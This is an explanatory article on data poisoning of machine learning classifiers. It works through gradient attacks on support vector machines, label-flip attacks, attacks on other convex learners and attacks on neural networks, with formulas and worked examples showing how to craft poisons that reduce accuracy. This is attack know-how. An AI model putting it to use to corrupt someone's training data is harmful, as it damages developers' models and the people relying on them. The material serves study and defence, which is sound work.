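# Poisoning the training data of neural networks: gradient methods and learned generators, compared with attacks on support vector machines

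## What is data poisoning, and what problem must the attacker solve?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds crafted examples, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model makes more mistakes, or makes particular mistakes that suit the attacker. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack of this kind dates from 2006 and misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In a more general approach, the attacker uses calculus to work out which small change to an example would make the trained model worse, makes that change, and repeats. Researchers did this for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in 2012, and for neural networks in 2017.

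A *poison* is a training example (an input and its label) that the attacker has crafted. All other training examples are *clean*. The *target model* is the model whose training the attacker wants to damage.

Attackers can poison training data because outsiders supply so much of it. PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, pointed out that a malicious user could gradually reduce such a service's accuracy by sending it false corrections. Their example was hypothetical, but spammers have attacked Gmail in this way by reporting huge volumes of their own spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early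 2018. These attacks were crude, because the spammers supplied wrong labels in bulk without optimising the content of the messages.

### Training, and three sets of data

A classifier turns an input (say, the 784 pixel values of a small image of a handwritten digit) into a label, and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, determines how. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times: compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in weight space where the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a little the opposite way. In symbols,

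$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, w_t),$$

where $D_{tr}$ is the training data and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Every training example contributes its own term to that gradient. An attacker who adds an example therefore adds a pull on the weights, and the pull recurs each time training comes round to it.

Developers normally keep two further sets of examples out of training. They use the validation data to compare versions of the model and make design choices, and the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. In poisoning research, the attacker also has a validation set, made of clean examples, and uses it to score candidate poisons. Because the attacker chooses the poisons for their effect on these examples, the error on them is a biased estimate of the harm, and a fair estimate requires separate test data.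 For their experiments on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 images for training, 1,000 for the attacker's validation set and 8,000 for the test. *Accuracy damage* means test accuracy before poisoning minus test accuracy after it, in percentage points.

### Kinds of attack

An *accuracy-degrading attack* aims to raise errors on inputs in general. It is also commonly called an "indiscriminate" or "availability" attack, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses "untargeted". Two other families of poisoning leave overall accuracy mostly intact. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one photograph of a dog. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger. For example, a poisoned traffic-sign classifier works normally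 on most signs but classifies stop signs as speed limit signs when they have a yellow sticker on them.

Poisoning changes the weights a model learns, so that it makes mistakes on inputs nobody has altered. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model and leaves its weights unchanged.

For tasks with more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish error-generic attacks, in which the attacker wants any wrong answer, from error-specific attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular one, such as 8s read as 3s. Most accuracy-degrading attacks on neural networks are error-generic.

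An attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy is easy to notice, which limits who can use it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that such an attack makes little sense for a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer, because the customer would check the accuracy and reject the model. The attacker usually supplies data and leaves the training to the victim.

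### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, researchers assume the attacker has full knowledge of the target: the training data, the architecture, the training algorithm, and sometimes the trained weights. This assumption is common but seldom realistic, and researchers use it to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the target and can at most send queries to the model. Gray-box attacks fall between these two, with the attacker lacking one or more pieces of information and finding substitutes. An attacker without the training data may collect similar data. An attacker who doesn't know the model, or cannot compute an attack on it, may train a *surrogate model*, craft poisons against it, and rely on them to harm the target too.

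Papers on neural networks differ in what they assume the attacker knows, which matters when comparing their results. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows the network's structure and exact weights. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) gives the attacker the training data, the target model and the training procedure, but not the test data.

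Apart from what they know, attackers differ in how much control they have over the data. The weakest and most plausible kind of control is the ability to add examples to a clean set, either by sending them to whoever compiles the data or by posting them on the web for a scraper to collect. Replacing or editing existing examples is harder because it generally requires access to the developer's database. Some attacks alter nearly every training example by an amount too small to see. Cinà and colleagues consider this a very demanding assumption for an attacker. It better fits a data set's owner who wants to make the data useless to anyone who trains on it without permission, which Lu and colleagues treat as a different problem.

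Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the input, the label, or both. A label-flip attack changes only the label, while a clean-label attack changes the input and keeps the label correct. Malware detection is a natural example of the clean-label case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures. Yang and colleagues assume the strongest kind of attacker, who chooses both the input and the label.

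The *poisoning budget* is the number of poisons as a percentage of the training set, but the denominator varies. Lu and colleagues divide by the size of the clean training set. By that convention, adding 60 poisons to 1,000 clean images gives a budget of 6%, close to the 5.7% obtained by dividing by the combined set. The gap matters more with 20 poisons and 100 clean emails, where the two figures are 20% and 16.7%. It also matters whether poisons are added to the clean examples or replace them. Replacement removes clean examples as well as adding false evidence, whereas an attacker who can only add poisons will never control the whole set, however large the budget.

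### The bilevel problem

Suppose the attacker knows enough to simulate the training. The best poisons are those that leave the trained model with the highest loss on clean data. Write $D_p$ for the poisons, $D_{val}$ for the attacker's clean validation set and $w^*$ for the weights that come out of training. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

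The attacker chooses which poisoned examples to add to the training data so that the trained model does as badly as possible on the validation data. The developer then trains as usual, finding the weights with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation whose result depends on the solution of another optimisation inside it. Lu and colleagues describe it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer, by training, makes the best response to the poisoned data.

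The two levels of the problem conflict because the clean training data and the validation data come from the same source, so weights that fit the clean training data tend to do well on the validation data. The attacker therefore needs poisons that the network cannot fit without fitting the clean data less well.

Lu and colleagues object to choosing poisons that maximize the *training* loss, because this objective need not reflect the effect on test data. A few examples that no model could fit would raise the training loss, but might leave predictions on clean inputs almost unchanged. The objective might seem simpler because the attacker would be maximizing the same quantity that the learner minimizes.

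The same formulation describes a targeted attack if the outer loss runs over a few chosen inputs instead of a representative validation set. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it this way against models that predict numbers, and notes that the poisons can be optimised one at a time, in small batches, or all together. The formulation is still in use: *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it as a test case for general-purpose solvers, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) models the attack as a bilevel game between attacker and defender.

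In practice people simplify. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise a single poison at a time and hold its label fixed. They start from a copy of a training example, give it a wrong label, and then adjust only the input. Call that input $x$. To improve it step by step, the attacker needs the derivative of the validation loss with respect to $x$, the *attack gradient*. The poison is not in the validation set, so it can affect the validation loss only by way of the trained weights, and the chain rule gives

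$$\nabla_{x} L(D_{val}, w^*) \;=\; \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{w} L(D_{val}, w^*).$$

(The general version has one more term, for models in which the poison enters the prediction rule directly. That can happen with some support vector machines, but not with an ordinary neural network.)

The right-hand factor is easy to compute. It is the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights, the same kind of quantity that training computes at every step. The hard part is the other factor, $\partial w^*/\partial x$, which measures how the trained weights would shift if the poison changed slightly.

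A toy model shows both at work. Let the model be a single number $w$, and let training bring it as close as possible, in squared error, to $n$ clean numbers with mean $m$. The attacker may add one number $x$. Training then returns the average of everything, $w^* = (nm + x)/(n+1)$, and so $\partial w^*/\partial x = 1/(n+1)$. With 99 clean numbers, moving the poison by 1 moves the model by 0.01. If the validation numbers also have mean $m$, their average squared error has slope $2(w^* - m)$ in the weight, and multiplying the two factors gives an attack gradient of

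$$\frac{2(x - m)}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The gradient points away from $m$ on whichever side the poison lies, so the attacker should move $x$ outwards, and the formula sets no limit on how far. Real formulations therefore restrict the poison to a set of permitted inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The starting point also matters, because the gradient is zero at $m$ and gives the attacker no direction.

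The toy example is easy because $w^*$ has a formula. For a support vector machine, the conditions that hold at the optimum give the hard factor, $\partial w^*/\partial x$, exactly. A neural network has no such formula, and its weights come from many small training steps. Yang and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs. Even for that network, $\partial w^*/\partial x$ is a table of roughly 40 million numbers, and finding it exactly takes too much computation for networks of useful size.

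### Two ways to measure the damage

Suppose the attacker has a poison. Researchers have tested what it does in two quite different ways.

In the *single-update setting*, the network has already finished training on clean data. It takes one training step on the poison alone,

$$w' = w - \alpha\,\nabla_w L_p(w),$$

where $L_p$ is the loss on the poison and $\alpha$ the step size, and the experimenter then measures its accuracy. Yang and colleagues worked this way. They had in mind devices such as speech recognisers on phones, which go on learning from the inputs they collect. The idea of a system that keeps learning in use is not far-fetched: Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, assume continuous or periodic retraining on operational data as part of a general AI system. One weight step on one stranger's example, with no clean data alongside it, is still an extreme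 version of it.

The other test is *retraining from scratch*. The experimenter adds the poisons to the clean training data, trains a new model from random weights by the usual procedure, and compares its test accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean data. Lu and colleagues argue for this test because developers generally train a model until it converges before deploying it.

Poison can do far more damage in a single update than when the network is retrained from scratch. In the single-update setting, the MNIST network of Yang and colleagues began at 96.82% accuracy, and an optimised poison reduced it to about 9%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Even without optimisation, one update on an ordinary image with a wrong label reduced accuracy to around 70%, a loss of some 27 points. Lu and colleagues also tested wrong labels on MNIST, but they added them to the clean data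 with a budget of 3% and retrained from scratch. Those mislabelled images, more than a thousand of them, lowered the accuracy of a three-layer network from 98.04% to 97.99%, a loss of 0.05 points. The two networks have different architectures, but that is unlikely to explain why one wrong label did hundreds of times the harm of more than a thousand.

The training procedure explains it much better. In the single update, the poison alone determines the direction of the step, and the experimenter measures the network before any later step can undo the harm. When a developer retrains on everything, a single poison among $N$ examples has a weight of about $1/N$ in the average gradient, and the clean examples keep moving the weights back towards a good fit throughout training. Yang and colleagues conceded that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken their attack.

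The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a poison that works through a slight, steady influence over a whole training run may do very little in one step on a finished network. Targeted attacks can similarly work in one setting and fail in another. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes poisons whose representations in the early layers of a pretrained network closely match those of the input the attacker wants misclassified. These poisons work if the victim retrains only the last part of the network, but if the victim also updates the early layers, the resemblance disappears and the attack fails.

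## How is a support vector machine poisoned?

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes. In its simplest form it computes a score,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

and assigns the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is the set of points whose score is zero: a line when inputs have two numbers, a flat surface when they have more. The weights $w$ set the boundary's direction, and the bias $b$ shifts it sideways.

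Many boundaries can usually separate the two classes of training data if any can. SVM training finds the one with the widest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The weights are usually scaled so that the nearest points have scores of $+1$ and $-1$. The margin is then $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so a wide margin means small weights.

Real classes overlap, so training has to tolerate some points on the wrong side. The *hinge loss* sets the penalty. For a point with label $y$ it is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero if the point lies on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and grows steadily from there. A point labelled $+1$ with a score of 0.4 costs 0.6, even though the classifier gets it right. With a score of $-2$ it costs 3. Training minimises

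$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

where the constant $C$ sets the price of violations against the benefit of a wide margin. This function is convex (bowl-shaped), so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the position of the minimum obeys equations that an attacker can write down.

### Three groups of training points

At the minimum, the weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs:

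$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

The number $\alpha_i$, the *dual variable* of point $i$, measures how hard that point pulls on the boundary. Its value goes with the point's position:

| Group | Position | Dual variable |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Correct side, beyond the margin: $y_i f(x_i) > 1$ | $\alpha_i = 0$ |
| Margin support vectors | Exactly on the margin: $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ |
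| Error support vectors | Inside the margin or on the wrong side: $y_i f(x_i) < 1$ | $\alpha_i = C$ |

Deleting every reserve point and retraining would give the same boundary, so a poisoning point that ends up as a reserve point is useless to the attacker. An error support vector affects the boundary, and its dual variable is the largest any point can have.

Substituting the sum into the score gives $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, x_i^\top x + b$, in which the training inputs appear only through inner products. SVMs get curved boundaries by replacing the inner product with a *kernel* $K(x_i, x)$, a function that equals the inner product of transformed versions of the two inputs in a larger "feature space" but can be computed without transforming them. A common choice is the RBF kernel, $K(x,z) = \exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x-z\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close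 to 0 for distant ones.

### How the boundary responds to a moving poison

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced the gradient attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They assume a white-box attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The attacker copies a training point from one class and gives it the other class's label. Keeping that label fixed, the attacker then moves the point step by step to raise the hinge loss on a clean validation set.

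To choose which direction to move the poison $x_c$, the attacker needs to know how a small move would change the trained SVM. The amount by which point $i$ clears the margin is $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a minimum require $g_i$ to be zero for margin support vectors, positive for reserve points and negative for error support vectors. They also require $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. After the poison moves, the retrained SVM must satisfy these conditions too.

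Suppose the move is so small that no point changes group. Reserve points then keep a dual variable of 0, and error support vectors keep theirs at $C$. If the poison is itself an error support vector, its own $\alpha_c$ stays at $C$ too. That leaves only the bias and the dual variables of the margin support vectors free to change. There are exactly as many equations as unknowns, since each margin support vector must stay on the margin and the sum must stay at zero. Differentiating those equations gives a linear system:

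$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial x_c \\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, the subscript $s$ stands for the margin support vectors, and $c$ stands for the poison. The right-hand side is the disturbance that moving the poison causes at the margin. Solving the system gives the adjustment that cancels this disturbance.

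In a two-dimensional example with a linear kernel and $C = 1$, the only margin support vectors are $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, 0)$ with label $-1$. The weights are then $(1, 0)$, the bias is 0, and the boundary is the vertical axis. The poison point $x_c$ has label $-1$ and is an error support vector, so its term in the sum for $w$ is $-x_c$.

If the attacker moves the poison up by 0.1, its term changes by $(0, -0.1)$. Both margin support vectors have a vertical coordinate of 0, so their scores don't change and their terms don't need to adjust. The new weights are $(1, -0.1)$, and the boundary tilts by about 6 degrees.

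If the attacker moves the poison right by 0.1 instead, its term changes by $(-0.1, 0)$, which would leave both margin support vectors inside the margin. Retraining prevents this by raising each of their dual variables by 0.05, which adds $(0.1, 0)$ back, so the boundary does not move. In general, with a linear kernel, changes in the dual variables of the margin support vectors cancel the effect of any movement of the poison along the directions that join those vectors, and only the rest of the movement affects the boundary.

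### The attack gradient and the loop

The attacker inserts these responses into the derivative of the validation loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left( Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right).$$

The sum runs over the validation points that have a non-zero hinge loss. The outer terms in the brackets carry the effect of retraining. The middle term is there because the poison, as a support vector, appears in the scoring formula itself. (The formula printed in the 2012 paper lacks the leading minus sign. The loss rises as $g_k$ falls, so an attacker who copied the printed version literally would move the poison the wrong way.)

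The whole attack is then a loop:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data, then add the mislabelled copy and update the solution.
2. Solve the linear system and compute the attack gradient.
3. Move the poison a small fixed distance along the gradient, and pull it back if it leaves the permitted range.
4. Update the SVM for the new position, and repeat until the validation loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

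Biggio and colleagues update the SVM with a method from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which avoids retraining from scratch. A new point's dual variable starts at zero, and the algorithm raises it gradually while adjusting the margin support vectors to keep the KKT conditions satisfied. Whenever a point is about to change group, the algorithm stops, revises the groups and the matrix, and continues. It reaches the same solution as ordinary training in a finite number of steps.

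The groups can therefore change between steps of the attack without causing a problem, but if they change *within* a step, the gradient becomes inaccurate, because it is calculated as if they were fixed. In the example of the poison moving right, if both margin support vectors already have dual variables of 0.97, these can rise by only 0.03 before they reach $C$, so they can absorb only the first 0.06 of the movement. Beyond that the weights begin to change, while the gradient still predicts no change. Finding the largest safe step in advance is difficult, and trying several lengths would require a slow update for each, so Biggio and colleagues use many tiny steps.

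The attack also stops making progress if the poisoning point moves far enough onto its own label's side to become a reserve point. Its dual variable is then zero, and since every term of the gradient contains that variable as a factor, the gradient is zero too and gives no direction for moving the point. To avoid this, the attacker starts with a point well inside the other class.

The attack also works on non-linear SVMs. The poison point's position enters the equations only through kernel values, so the attack requires only the derivative of the kernel with respect to the input. This derivative is $x_i$ for the linear kernel and $\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ for the RBF kernel. The 2012 attack changes the actual input values, whereas earlier attacks on non-linear classifiers constructed their points in feature space, where an attacker has no practical way to place them.

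The derivative of the RBF kernel shrinks with distance, so a faraway poison point has little influence. With a linear kernel the influence does not shrink, and the validation loss can keep rising as the point moves outwards, as in the toy model that averages its data. The attacker therefore has to limit how far the point can move.

### What one poison did to a digit classifier

The first test used two clouds of points in the plane, drawn from normal distributions centred at $-1.5$ and $+1.5$ on the horizontal axis, with 25 training points and 500 validation points in each class. Because brute force is possible in two dimensions, Biggio and colleagues trained an SVM for each position of the poisoning point across a square, mapped the resulting hinge loss and classification error, and drew the attack's path on the map. With a linear kernel, the point moved to a corner of the box it was confined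 to. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a local peak of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the square. The two maps looked much alike, which matters because the attacker maximises hinge loss to cause classification errors.

The second test used pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) with a linear kernel, $C = 1$, 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown, a single poison, a budget of about 1%, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, an accuracy damage of between 10 and 18 points. The starting image was already a mislabelled digit, so the first point on each error curve shows the effect of an ordinary label flip. The error rose well above that level as the optimisation continued.

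The finished poison images were blurry, and each had come to look more like the digit named by its false label. The foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0.

Those single-poison figures are less typical than they look. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the same experiment and adds that each result was the best of five restarts. A real attacker could also restart and use the validation set to choose the best result. But when the researchers averaged over many random draws of the data, without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The results also varied a great deal between draws, which the researchers attributed to the small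 samples. The averages are a better guide to what to expect, but even they come from a training set of 100 images, where each poison has far more influence than it would among thousands.

The error was generally higher on the validation set than on the test set. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the validation set's smaller size. Optimising the poison against the validation images would also raise the error on them relative to the test set.

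An attacker faces two further obstacles in practice. First, the method assumes that the poison keeps its false label, but a spam filter gets its labels from users, and a spammer cannot guarantee how they will mark a message. Second, the attacker must turn the optimised numbers back into a real object. For a digit, the numbers are the image, but for an email, the attacker would have to write a message that produces them. As a defence, the 2014 chapter suggests a loss with a maximum value, such as the "ramp loss", which would limit the harm any one point can do, but the training problem would no longer be convex.

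### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker may be able to corrupt labels without changing inputs. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) approached this attack with heuristics. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, posed it as the bilevel problem of finding the set of flips, within a budget, that gives the retrained SVM the highest loss. There is no gradient to follow because a label is either flipped or not, and there are too many combinations to check them all. The researchers tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples, which meant more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

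Their substitute, ALFA, searches for a relabelled training set on which the original classifier has a high loss and the retrained classifier has a low one. If the retrained SVM fits labels that the original fits badly, the boundary must have moved a long way. The algorithm temporarily allows fractional flips and alternates between two easy problems, fitting the classifier to the current flips and choosing the best flips for the current classifier. It usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

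On an artificial data set of 100 points with an RBF kernel, flipping 20 labels chosen by ALFA raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4%, while flipping 20 random labels raised it only to 4.0%. Xiao and colleagues then measured how many labels an attacker must flip to bring an SVM to 50% error on ten real data sets, with 200 training examples each. With an RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten, between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, compared with 6.6% to 41.8% for random flips. With a linear kernel, ALFA's advantage mostly disappeared, and the far simpler method of flipping the points furthest from the boundary did as well or better on five of the ten.

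These budgets are not comparable with those of the 2012 gradient attack, because a label flip replaces a clean example instead of adding a new one to the training set.

### Attacks without the hard derivative

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids the bilevel problem by having the attacker and the learner optimise the same quantity, the loss on the whole training set, including the poisons. The attacker maximises this loss and the learner minimises it. For any fixed model, the worst poison is then the permitted example with the highest loss. The algorithm finds that example and updates the model slightly using that example and the clean data. It repeats this once for each poison in the budget, and the examples it finds make up the attack.

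The same calculation gives an approximate upper limit on the damage from *any* attack of that size, which no earlier method could provide. The limit assumes that the data set is large enough for training and test losses to agree, and that the defender's outlier filter leaves the clean data largely intact. On a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data that passed such a filter raised an SVM's test error from 12% to 23%.

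The weakness, which Lu and colleagues object to, is that poisons can raise the training loss without harming predictions on clean inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is close only if the trained model fits the poisons well. Lu and colleagues describe a later fix, in which the attacker first picks a set of bad weights as a target, usually by training on data with a much larger share of flipped labels. The attacker then looks for poisons on which the current model has a high loss and the target model a low one. This is close to ALFA's principle, since training on such poisons favours the target weights over the current ones. The method depends on having a suitable target, and the chosen weights may not be the most harmful ones the budget could achieve.

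### Other convex learners

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, kept the derivative and extended the 2012 idea from SVMs to a broad family of models whose training is a convex problem with well-behaved optimality conditions. Their attacker edits existing examples to steer the model towards chosen weights, with a penalty for every change. In one experiment, on 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties, the attacker altered the data until alcohol appeared to be the only property related to quality. In another, the attacker hid the decline in the number of days a year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stays frozen. When the penalty was the total size of the changes, the attack with the smallest penalty altered a single year's figure by a large amount. None of these attackers was trying to lower accuracy in general, so the experiments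 do not add to the evidence on accuracy damage.

The general formula is short. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the weights is zero, and it must still be zero after a poison $x$ moves and the model retrains. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x} = -\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w\,\partial x}.$$

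The last factor is the *mixed second derivative*, which measures how the gradient in the weights changes when the poison's input changes. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. In the toy model that averages $n$ clean numbers and one poison, with squared-error loss, $H$ is $2(n+1)$ and the mixed second derivative is $-2$, which gives $1/(n+1)$ as before. For logistic regression, another standard classifier, Mei and Zhu point out that the Hessian is always invertible when the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Their spam classifier had 57 input features, so its Hessian had only a few thousand entries.

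## Why did attacks on neural networks come later?

The first gradient attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017, five years after the gradient attack on support vector machines (SVMs). The researchers who developed them gave two explanations for the delay. Yang and colleagues suggested a "vague mathematic understanding" of networks, and in particular the lack of an explicit formula for the second derivative an attacker needs. Muñoz-González and colleagues pointed to the older gradient method, which assumes that the attacker can solve the training problem exactly. Researchers could have derived the formula decades earlier. The need for an exact solution is a real problem, but it turned out to hinder attackers less than the theory suggests.

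### Was a formula missing?

Yang and colleagues needed the mixed second derivative of the loss on the poison. They thought it was hard to compute, either with a formula or with anything like backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradients by working backwards from the output layer.

In full, this derivative is a huge table, but the attacker needs only its product with a single vector. In the single-update setting, let $v$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the updated weights. The attack gradient is then

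$$-\alpha \left(\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\,\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} v \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L_p(w + hv) - \nabla_x L_p(w)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. Both terms in the numerator are ordinary gradients with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs backpropagation at two slightly different settings of the weights, subtracts one result from the other and divides by $h$. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave this approximation in the same year. Yang and colleagues instead estimated the effect of each of the 784 pixels separately.

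The trick comes from *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993), which uses it to approximate the product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector $v$ as $Hv \approx [\nabla_w L(w+hv) - \nabla_w L(w)]/h$. Subtracting two nearly equal vectors loses precision on a computer, so Pearlmutter computed the limit as $h \to 0$ exactly, by differentiating every line of the backpropagation procedure with respect to $h$.

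For example, the two-weight loss $L = w_1^2 w_2$ has gradient $(2w_1w_2,\; w_1^2)$. At $w = (1, 2)$, moving a distance $h$ along $v = (1, 0)$ changes the gradient to $(4 + 4h,\; 1 + 2h + h^2)$. Its rate of change at $h = 0$ is $(4, 2)$, which equals $Hv$ and can be found without writing down $H$. For a real network, computing the exact product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

Pearlmutter credited Werbos with finding the same algorithm in 1988. Bishop (1992), in *Exact Calculation of the Hessian Matrix for the Multilayer Perceptron*, showed how to compute every entry of the Hessian, and listed fast retraining after a small change in the training data as one of its uses. A poisoner wants to calculate something very similar. In 2012, the year of the SVM attack, *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* referred to automatic methods for exact Hessian-vector products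 as existing tools.

### What the exact gradient costs

A single update requires no Hessian, but retraining does. The formula for $\partial w^*/\partial x$ in convex learners follows from the stationarity condition, that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the end of training and again after the poison moves and the model retrains. Putting that formula into the chain rule gives the attack gradient for any learner with a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian:

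$$\nabla_x L(D_{val}, w^*) = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w\,\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(D_{val}, w^*).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the change in the weights that would most increase the validation loss. The inverse Hessian enlarges that change along directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because the weights can move further there without raising the training loss much. The mixed derivative then converts the result into a change to the pixels.

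For a model with $p$ weights, storing the Hessian $H$ takes memory of order $p^2$, and inverting it takes time of order $p^3$. The small digit classifier of Yang and colleagues has 50,890 weights including biases. Its Hessian has 2.6 billion entries and fills about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than the 8 gigabytes on the graphics card they used. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations, and the attacker must repeat this after every change to the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, whose Hessian would fill some 800 gigabytes. The linear system in the 2012 SVM attack, which used 100 training images, had at most about a hundred rows.

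An attacker can also avoid inverting the Hessian. The formula needs only the vector $u = H^{-1}\nabla_w L$, which solves $Hu = \nabla_w L$. The conjugate gradient method finds $u$ by minimising $\tfrac12 u^\top H u - u^\top \nabla_w L$, using one Hessian-vector product per step. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. Pearlmutter also described this use of Hessian-vector products.

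According to Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, one step takes on the order of $np$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. With 60,000 images and the small digit classifier, a hundred steps would take about $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations, several hundred times fewer than the inversion, and would require storing only a few lists of 50,890 numbers in memory. Koh and Liang also tried a version that needs less computation because it uses one random training example per step. On a digit classifier without hidden layers, it gave accurate results from 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set.

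### Training that stops early, and losses with many minima

Muñoz-González and colleagues recommended these shortcuts for convex models, but objected that the formula holds only where the gradient of the training loss is very close to zero. Developers of neural networks usually stop training well before that point, and continuing could take more computation than the attacker has available.

In the toy model that averages 99 clean numbers and one poison, the formula overestimates the poison's effect if training stops early. Suppose each training step closes 1% of the remaining distance to the average, and training stops after 100 steps. The model has then covered 63% of the distance, so moving the poison by 1 moves the model by 0.0063 instead of the 0.01 that the formula predicts.

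This error affects only the length of the attack gradient when there is one weight, but with many weights it also changes the gradient's direction, because training proceeds at a different speed along each direction in weight space. The errors are largest in the flat directions, since gradient descent moves slowest there and the inverse Hessian magnifies them most.

A network's loss is also non-convex, with many stationary points. The formula describes how one of them shifts when the poison moves, but a developer who retrains from new random weights may arrive at a different one. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which breaks the conjugate gradient method, or the Hessian may have no inverse. For example, many networks use hidden units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights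 out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so without a penalty on large weights, the loss is flat along that path.

Koh and Liang tested how much this matters in practice. They trained a small convolutional network, with 2,616 weights, on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps, it had not converged, and its loss did not curve upwards in every direction. They added a small constant to the curvature in all directions. This fix, known as damping, makes the equation solvable and limits how far the inverse Hessian can magnify the flat directions. They predicted how the loss on a test image would change if they removed each of the 100 most influential training examples. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

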